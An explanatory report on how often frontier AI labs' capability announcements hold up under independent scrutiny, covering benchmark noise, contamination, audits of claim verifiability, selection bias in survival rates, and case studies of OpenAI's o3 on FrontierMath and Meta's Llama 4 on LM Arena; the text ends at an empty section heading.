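# How often frontier AI labs' capability announcements survive independent scrutiny

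## What is a capability announcement, and when has it survived scrutiny?

A capability announcement is a company's public statement about what its AI system did or can do. Most of the consequential ones come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. On May 20, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed this conjecture in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Other announcements report new materials, software security flaws, or record scores on standard tests.

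An announcement usually contains several capability claims, each a single checkable statement about what an AI system did or can do. For example, an outsider can test the claim "Our new model answered 90% of these 198 questions correctly," but "Our new model is a leap forward" is too vague to check.

### Where announcements appear, and who acts on them

Labs announce results in research papers, blog posts, livestreamed launches and staff social media posts. With a new model, they usually also publish a system card, a long document on the model's test results and known risks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and concludes that press releases and company blogs have largely displaced peer-reviewed literature as the place where developers establish how good their models are.

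The form of an announcement limits what a reader can check. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that for the unit distance result, OpenAI published the proof, a blog post, and a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance. A chart in a livestream may give only a number. A lab can also state a result's conditions carefully in a paper and leave them out of a post, so a checker has to start from the exact words and their date.

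Governments and investors often act within days of a capability announcement. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed how good its model Claude Mythos Preview was at finding software vulnerabilities. That same week the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the risk to banks (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026). Investors sold software and security stocks (CRN, *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*). Test results also inform decisions about which AI systems to buy, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* from NIST, the US standards agency. Where rigorous independent validation is missing, outsiders often judge a lab partly by its own claims, as Chaudhury points out in *From Claim to Check*.

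### How people test a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, and a model's score is the share it gets right. With so few questions, chance alone moves the score. For a model that gets about 77% right, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or roughly three percentage points. When the research group Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and sampling settings, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, differences that Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* treats as statistically insignificant. A two-point lead on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

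A score also depends on the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of tries that the evaluator allows. When a model works as an agent, the most important factor is often the scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The number of tries can matter even more. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, it solves it at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.2, it succeeds 20% of the time with one try and 89% of the time with ten. Both figures are accurate, but a lab misleads its readers if it reports the 89% without saying that the model had ten tries.

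Another problem is contamination, where test questions or answers were in the model's training data, so the model may be recalling answers it appears to work out. The usual defense is held-out problems, which the test's owner keeps secret from the developer. For this reason, NIST has begun a program that tests models on data it does not release. Testers can also write new questions. For a February 2026 challenge called First Proof, mathematicians chose ten research-level questions unlikely to have appeared in any training data, and AI models solved over half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

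Keeping test questions secret does not stop an evaluator from adjusting the prompts until the score on those questions looks good. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to tune the setup on one set of questions and report results on another. It ranks not doing so among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing.

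Mathematics allows a stricter check. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a Lean certificate is a proof written in it. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the placeholder "sorry", so a checker also looks for those. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the files for OpenAI's ten August results list no such placeholders in the main formalized results. A certificate proves the statement as someone encoded it in Lean, but does not establish that this statement matches the theorem in the paper.

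### The parts of a claim

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a young mathematics enthusiast working with a friend, posted an AI-written proof of Erdős Problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model had, on its own, resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, which made the claim false whether or not the proof was correct. Barreto acknowledged the mistake.

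A claim like Barreto's has several parts that can fail separately. The result may be false or already known, the AI may have had help, the result may not hold outside the conditions tested, or it may matter less than the announcement suggests.

A claim to have proved a result is true if the argument is valid and proves that result. A claimed benchmark score is true if the model got that score under the stated setup. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the proposition encoded in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the broader achievement advertised in the announcement. Whether the encoded proposition matches the theorem is a question of mathematical meaning. Deciding whether the theorem amounts to the advertised achievement requires judgment about earlier work, significance and credit, which a proof checker can't provide.

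Whether a result is new depends on the existing literature, which is hard to search. The list of Erdős problems that AI developers use most is on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, where "open" can mean only that no one has told Bloom of a solution. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that the site marked as open. The team had solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more.

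Autonomy comes in degrees. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, openly reports that its authors chose some of the problems, ran the process, picked out the outputs worth checking, verified the mathematics, judged its significance and edited the text. Readers easily overlook that selection is a form of help, and to judge its effect they need to know how many attempts were behind the reported successes. Another DeepMind team gave this number in May 2026, when it reported that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems.

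Evaluators use the term "external validity" for whether a result holds outside the tested conditions. The question arises mostly with benchmarks, since a model that does well on multiple-choice science questions may not be useful in a laboratory. It also arises in mathematics when a lab goes from claiming that a model solved a particular problem to claiming that it can do research.

Announcements can exaggerate a result's significance more than anything else without saying anything false. For example, an announcement can truthfully say that a problem was open for fifty years even if nobody had tried to solve it. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never received serious study.

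Tao keeps these parts separate in his own announcements, so a reader can test them one at a time. In January 2026 he wrote that AI had solved Erdős Problem 728 "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. He added that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. As far as he knew, the result was not in the literature, although similar results with similar proofs were.

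### Four outcomes and how to assign them

Each part of a claim can end in one of four ways:

- Confirmed: an independent check supports the claim at the strength and scope first stated.
- Qualified: the core holds, but someone had to correct its scope, size, novelty, test conditions or degree of autonomy.
- Overturned: someone showed the central assertion to be false, or the lab withdrew it.
- Unsettled: no one independent has checked the claim, or the checks are incomplete or in conflict.

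"Unsettled" means that the evidence is insufficient, not that the claim is false. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends allowing evaluators to report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, because otherwise a company could pass by withholding information.

An announcement should be judged by its original wording. If a lab writes "solved" and later changes it to "found existing solutions to", the correction is part of the lab's response and doesn't change the outcome of the original claim. Judging the original wording also protects labs from unfair criticism. Mathematicians substantially improved on OpenAI's unit distance result within weeks, but OpenAI had announced a counterexample, which still stands.

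A claim counts as "qualified" only if a correction to it would change a reader's conclusion. Correcting a misprint in a lemma does not meet this standard, and neither does an outsider's score of 79% on a 198-question test where the lab reported 80%. A correction that shows staff supplied the key idea for work the lab described as autonomous does meet it. Some cases will be borderline because an investor and a number theorist can draw different conclusions from the same sentence.

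Critics make mistakes too, so an objection needs testing before it counts against a claim. One early audit of OpenAI's August results found what looked like a reversed condition in a proof about quantum games. The manuscript's formula gave the probability that an event fails, marked by a bar over the symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to give the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it once they looked at the typeset page. Sienicki and Sienicki, who took part in that audit, propose sorting reviewers' findings into confirmed errors, unresolved gaps, omissions that a reader can fill in, and checks that did not go deep enough. Only a confirmed error in a central step is enough to overturn a claim to have proved a theorem. An omission that a reader can fill in does not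 affect the claim, while unresolved gaps and insufficient checks leave it unsettled.

### Degrees of independence

An independent check is done by people who did not make the claim and do not rely on the claimant for the verdict. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum from first-party evaluation, done in-house by the developer, through second-party evaluation, done under contract, to third-party evaluation, done by outsiders. In practice, third-party evaluators have their own interests.

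A rival lab has the expertise and computers to repeat almost any test, and no reason to flatter a competitor. But it gains when the competitor looks bad, so its criticisms deserve more checking than its praise. A paid evaluator may get more time and better access than other evaluators, but the client decides whether to hire it again. Disclosure and recusal can manage such financial conflicts, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. Most importantly, a check is not independent if the lab being tested can change or suppress the verdict, however good the work is.

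A benchmark's owner knows the test best and may hold its secret questions, but also has a stake in leading labs continuing to use it. Sometimes the owner is a lab. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the benchmark authors in their study worked in industry, compared with 39.0% in academia.

An unpaid expert is often the best available judge of a proof, but may still have ties to the lab. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto praised the unit distance proof in OpenAI's companion paper in May 2026, and in July he announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. His move is a poor reason to doubt the assessment, because eight other mathematicians commented in the same paper and anyone with the training can read the proof. Who checks a claim matters much more when the evidence is private, as with a score from an unreleased model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026)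 notes that in such cases developers decide who gets access and in what form.

### An invented example: "our model solved ten open problems"

Suppose a lab announces, "Our model solved ten open problems." Its blog post adds that the results are important across number theory and that the model is ready for research. The lab also publishes ten proofs, each with a Lean certificate.

Two number theorists with no ties to the lab compare the ten encoded statements with the problems as originally posed. The statements match and Lean accepts the proofs, which confirms that the claim is true.

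Then a reader finds solutions to nine of the ten problems in journals from the 1960s to the 1990s. "Open" meant that nobody had solved them, which was false for nine, so the claim of novelty is overturned. If the reader had found only two old solutions, eight open problems would have remained and the claim would have been qualified instead. The lab replies that the model found its proofs without looking anything up. That may be true, and it would be interesting, but it is a new claim and hard to check, since the old papers may have been in the training data. The lab's sentence is still reliable evidence that models can write correct proofs, but only one problem is left as evidence that they can extend mathematics.

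Suppose a lab announces that "our model solved" ten problems, which suggests that the model worked alone. The lab later discloses in a technical note that staff ran the model on 400 problems, picked the ten best proofs out of sixty candidates, and gave it a hint on two. The model did write the proofs, so the claim is qualified on autonomy. Readers who had assumed ten successes in ten attempts also learn that the rate was 2.5%.

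To test whether the model is ready for research, outsiders give the public version thirty fresh problems, and it solves none. The lab had used an unreleased model with a far larger computing budget, so this result doesn't refute its claim. Outsiders can't settle the claim until the lab lets them run the same model under the same conditions.

The lab described all ten theorems as important. Specialists say that two are regularly used in number theory and that the other eight are curiosities, so the claim of importance is also qualified.

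## How many claims can be checked at all, and why is a survival rate hard to estimate?

A survival rate would be the share of labs' capability claims that hold up when outsiders check them. It is hard to estimate because outsiders can't check most published claims using what the developers have released.

Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), checking whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it. On a six-field rubric, only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders lacked access to something the evaluation depended on. Developers could fix the first two problems by writing better documents, but that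 would not help where the model or the test questions are private. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims had been chosen at random, the true share of verifiable claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger audit from the same conference, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards, the descriptions developers post with their models on the website Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford University test suite. Mahule found 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Only 26.3% of the safety claims were well supported. These figures are compatible with Chaudhury's, because a claim can be well supported without giving readers enough information to verify it themselves.

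Unlike the two audits, Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined whether developers had tested what they claimed as new. The study covered open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In a random sample of 40 technical reports, developers made 73 claims that some part of a model's architecture or training was new. For 19 (26%), they compared the model with and without the new part while keeping size and training data the same. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things also changed, and 34 came with none. Two language models coded the claims and a third settled disagreements, but no human checked the coding. Türkoğlu stresses that an untested claim may still be true, but also cites earlier experiments in which most proposed changes to the standard architecture brought no improvement. A reader therefore has little reason to assume that an untested change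 helped.

### Missing test settings

Benchmark scores should be easier to check, since anyone with access to the model and the questions can rerun the test. To do that properly, they need the original settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and looked for two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the limit on how much text it may produce. Of their 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, 202 (95%) lacked at least one of these settings.

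OpenAI reported only 27 of the 213 results itself, so at least 175 of the incomplete ones came from other organizations. But where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders disclosed an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers disclosed none.

Three organizations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The difference is 71 problems, far too many to be chance. Reuel and colleagues think differences in setup are the likely cause. If a lab had announced 98%, one of these scores would seem to confirm the claim and the other to refute it. Without knowing the settings, a reader couldn't tell which to believe.

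Sometimes a replication fails because of a technical fault. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low but nonzero score. HELM publishes the answers, which made the fault visible. The two scores alone would not have explained why the replication failed.

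Most results are reported by only one party. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, this was true of 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had scored the same model on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That is a high rate of disagreement, but the threshold does not account for chance variation, and the collection is not a complete record of published results.

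Other surveys have found similar gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether they had released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. Companies often gave too little detail for this, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) covers 24 AI systems built to do scientific research. Of these systems, 83% had publicly available code, but only 38% had publicly available random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to repeat or follow a particular run.

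### No survival rate for the field

All these studies measure whether readers can check claims, not how many of the claims are right. No one has published a survival rate for frontier labs' capability claims as a whole. Even very large reviews have measured other things, such as how far the models tested in 18,574 academic papers trailed the best ones available (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Narrower counts exist, such as Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores and mathematicians' tallies of failed AI proofs, but a rate for one kind of claim is weak evidence about the others.

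Chaudhury's 21% can't substitute for a survival rate. If outsiders could check only 21 of 100 claims and confirmed every one, the number of true claims among the 100 could be anything from 21 to 100.

### Why collected cases mislead

The claims that outsiders have already examined are not a random sample, so the share that survived may not represent capability claims in general. Experts have limited time and tend to spend it on claims that look doubtful.

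Suppose labs make 100 claims, of which 80 are sound. Outsiders examine 20% of the sound claims and 80% of the unsound ones, which gives them 16 of each. Half of the claims they examine fail, although only a fifth of all the claims are unsound.

More generally, let *a* be the chance that outsiders examine a sound claim and *b* the chance that they examine an unsound one. If their verdicts are correct, then

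observed odds of survival = true odds × *a*/*b*

In the example, the true odds are 4 to 1 and *a*/*b* is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so the observed odds are 1 to 1. Collecting more cases in the same way does not help, because *a*/*b* stays the same. Someone who knew the ratio could correct for it, but estimating it would require verdicts on claims that nobody has examined.

Selection can also make labs look better than they are, because a lab that arranges an outside check will probably offer the claims it is most confident in. The table shows how the same 100 claims can produce very different survival rates.

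| How claims get into the count | Sound claims counted (of 80) | Unsound claims counted (of 20) | Apparent survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders pick 20% at random | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Outsiders pick mostly doubtful claims | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| The same, but they publish only half of their confirmations | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| Labs offer mostly their strongest claims | 64 | 4 | 94% |

Many confirmations probably go unpublished, because an outsider who reruns a benchmark and gets the lab's score has less to write about than one who gets a score ten points lower.

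The survival rate also depends on when the claims are counted. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that independent verification of benchmark scores comes weeks to months after a model's release, but some claims fail much faster. Barreto's claim about Erdős Problem 333 lasted a few hours. A count in the first weeks would therefore include the quick failures and miss many of the slower confirmations. The rate could also fall later if, for instance, someone discovered that a benchmark's answers had been in the training data.

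### What labs leave out

Labs decide which results to announce. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best models now score too high on these tests to be told apart, which is a good reason to drop the tests, but a developer may also have strategic reasons.

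A lab's published results can all be true even if it leaves out the bad ones. If a lab tried 400 problems and announced ten proofs, all of them correct, its survival rate would be 100%. A high survival rate would show that labs' statements are reliable, but not how often their models succeed.

Picking the best of several noisy scores does more harm, because it makes the published score too high. Suppose a lab tests ten equally good versions of a model on GPQA-Diamond, where each score has a standard error of about three points, and the errors are independent. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 4.6 points, above the true level. In practice, versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

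*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tests whether choosing among privately tested versions of a model could explain leads in published rankings. A failed test means only that selection could explain the lead, because readers can't tell from a published margin whether the company tested other versions in private.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also offers some evidence against the suspicion that labs choose their benchmarks strategically. It compares nine benchmarks on which frontier labs had published scores with ten on which they had not. If labs had tuned their models for the published benchmarks or reported only flattering scores, models should look more capable on those nine. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

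### Small numbers

Even an unbiased collection of cases can be too small to be much use. Suppose 12 of 15 claims survive, a rate of 80%. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, and the Wilson version works reasonably well for small samples. It contains every true rate *r* that lies close enough to the observed rate *p*:

|*p* − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

If 12 of 15 checked claims survive, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from about 55% to 93%. The failure rate across the whole field could therefore be anywhere from about one in fourteen to almost half. If 120 of 150 claims survived, the interval would narrow to between 73% and 86%.

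With so few cases, the survival rate also depends heavily on what counts as survival. If seven of the 12 surviving claims were fully confirmed and five were confirmed with qualifications, the rate would be 80% with the qualified claims included and 47% without them.

The formula also assumes the cases are independent, but claims from the same source often aren't. In Türkoğlu's sample, reports from 2025 contained 27 novelty claims, of which three (11%) had a controlled test. Nine of the 27 came from one report, on the model LongCat-Flash, and none of those nine had a controlled test. Without that report, the share would have been 17%.

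The same problem arises when one group does most of the checking. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiled 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, 52 of which came from a single program at METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Costa points out that these 52 are not independent replications, because shared tasks and methods can produce shared errors.

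Statisticians adjust for such clusters with a formula. If each document contributes *m* claims and the correlation between the outcomes of two claims from the same document is *ρ*, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With three claims per document and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so 150 claims give an estimate only as precise as 75 independent ones would.

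### What a fair sample would need

Social scientists have already done something similar on a large scale. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Other researchers reviewed the plans in advance, and most of the replications were large enough to be almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. The replications supported 151 claims, or 55.1%, with a 95% interval from 49.2% to 60.9%. The rate was 49.3% when counted by paper, which kept papers with many claims from dominating.

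A similar study of AI would have to start with a list of claims and a rule for which ones belong on it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) offers a definition that could be adapted, covering published assertions about the safety of highly capable models that are liable to inform governance, standards or procurement. For capability claims, the organizers could go through every announcement by a fixed set of labs over a year and record each claim that met the adapted definition. They would have to copy the original wording and finish the list before they knew the outcomes.

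They could then draw claims at random, taking a set number from each field so that benchmark scores did not crowd out mathematics, and weight the results to get an overall rate. Türkoğlu's study shows that this is feasible, but also that the list used for sampling can introduce bias. It started from 171 model architectures in a public software library but had to exclude 80 because they had no linked paper. Those were the least documented models, and probably the ones with the weakest evidence.

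The checking is harder to organize. If checkers can choose their claims, the selection effect returns. The US defense research agency DARPA funded a project to replicate claims from early research papers on COVID-19, and researchers picked claims that suited their expertise and schedules. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that they ran replications of 35 of the 100 eligible claims. Checking is also expensive. According to *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, the wider DARPA program planned to replicate only about 5% of the thousands of claims it covered. Rerunning a benchmark may take an afternoon, but making and testing a new material can take months.

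The organizers would therefore need to assign the checks, publish all the verdicts, and give every claim the same amount of time, such as a year from its announcement. Any claims still unsettled at the end have to stay in the denominator. If checkers reached a verdict on 60 of 100 sampled claims and confirmed 48, the result would be a range from 48%, if all 40 unsettled claims were false, to 88%, if they were all true, rather than the 80% found by counting only settled claims.

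## Do outsiders get the same benchmark scores as the labs?

Outsiders usually get the same scores as the labs on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 science questions. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models with scores from its own runs. It chose each developer's best model from those it had tested that were released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
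|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the published score and its own by the standard error of its own score. No result was beyond 1 in either direction, and statistical significance required a result beyond 1.96. This test is lenient for any single score, because a lab could overstate its result by three points and still pass. The average gap is more informative, and published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, with a standard error of about one point. Routine inflation of three points or more is therefore unlikely.

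Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The other seven scores came from the developers. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare, and its results confirm the labs' claims for these models on this test. But a multiple-choice test is easy to repeat, and much larger gaps between labs' and outsiders' scores have appeared on a mathematics benchmark where models can run code and work on a problem at length.

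### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a chart showing it had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had run the test itself, and the public could not yet use the model.

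OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, published a score of about 10% on that benchmark for the released model (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). A smaller model that OpenAI released at the same time, o4-mini, scored 15% to 19%.

A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32%, and Epoch AI found 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's comment on the difference: "We lack full insight into their methods."

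Chance can't explain gaps this large. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a different set of problems, more computing power or a more powerful scaffold. The o3 model had also changed.

OpenAI used 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI's standard set has 290 problems from February 2025. If OpenAI's problems were easier on average, its scores would be higher, but this could account for only part of the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Suppose that all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, and that o3 would also have solved the ten problems that Epoch AI made public and left out of its test. That would still be only 39 of 180, or 22%. The same calculation gives o3-mini at most 23%, well short of 32%. (Both figures assume that OpenAI's 180 problems all became part of the later collection.)

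Computing power probably mattered more. Models like o3 reason at length in writing before they answer, and they tend to score higher when they can write more. Epoch AI's setup stops a model after a fixed number of tokens (word fragments). In November 2025, Epoch AI raised this limit tenfold, to one million, because models were increasingly reaching it. If the old limit lowered o3's score in April, Epoch AI's 10% understates what the released model could do.

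The effect of the scaffold is harder to judge. Epoch AI publishes its prompt and code, and lets models run Python programs for up to 30 seconds at a time. OpenAI used its own internal scaffold, so outsiders can't measure how much it helped.

Better evidence that the change of model mattered comes from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tested both versions of o3 on its abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI. The preview scored 76% at a low computing setting and the released model 41%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model was smaller, had a different architecture and used less computing power. The preview had also trained on ARC's public practice puzzles, and OpenAI said the released model had not, so part of the 35-point drop may not reflect lower general ability. Computing power also affected the scores. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI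 o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview's score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when it used 172 times as much. A change of version is less likely to explain the difference in o3-mini's scores, because OpenAI reported the 32% for a model it was releasing.

Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied that the company had optimized the released o3 for speed, cost and everyday usefulness, so its results could differ from those of the version it had demonstrated (quoted by Candid.Technology).

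The outcome for o3 is "qualified", four months after the announcement. Epoch AI's result doesn't refute the 25.2%, because Epoch AI tested a different model under different conditions. It remains unknown whether the preview would have reached 25% in Epoch AI's setup. The main point of the announcement also held up, since even 10% was five times the previous record. But anyone who expected to buy a model that solved a quarter of these problems was expecting too much. The o3-mini score is qualified too, because it depends on a setup that OpenAI did not share.

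### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, so Epoch AI was not a complete outsider. Epoch AI did not mention the funding when it introduced the benchmark in November 2024. It first acknowledged it in a revised version of its paper on December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email, so many assumed that no AI company would see their work.

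According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. OpenAI would receive the problems in that set but not the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

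Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." The contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. But by Epoch AI's account, the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it had told only some of them.

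Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone could check that. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could still gain an advantage by using the problems to compare experimental models and keeping the changes that raised the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

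Later tests on held-out problems found no clear sign that OpenAI's access had inflated its scores. The easier tiers of FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, had 290 private problems, and OpenAI had solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 problems and 42% of the 53 held-out ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, the comparison could miss a real ten-point advantage.

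On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems and 5 of the 28 OpenAI had seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this as "no evidence of over-fitting". But the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the others. Both comparisons also involve models released long after o3, so they can't show whether access helped in December 2024.

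The funding gave Epoch AI a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, but Epoch still published a score 15 points below OpenAI's. This is good evidence that Epoch reported its results honestly.

On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed similar. The original scores from OpenAI and Epoch AI were therefore probably both too low, and agreement between them would not have revealed the errors.

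### Llama 4 on LM Arena

LM Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by having users compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. The entry near the top of LM Arena's ranking was a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation.

LM Arena, which had all the votes, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, The Decoder reported. LM Arena then ranked the downloadable version, which placed below rivals that were already months old, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

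Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. An executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LM Arena did not explicitly forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled the entry "Experimental". But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. LM Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and it tightened its rules.

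The outcome is "qualified", reached within days. Users did prefer the experimental version, so the ranking was accurate for the model named on the leaderboard, but it would have misled anyone choosing a model to download. The downloadable version's published GPQA score, however, was within one standard error of Epoch AI's.

### Reruns in 2026

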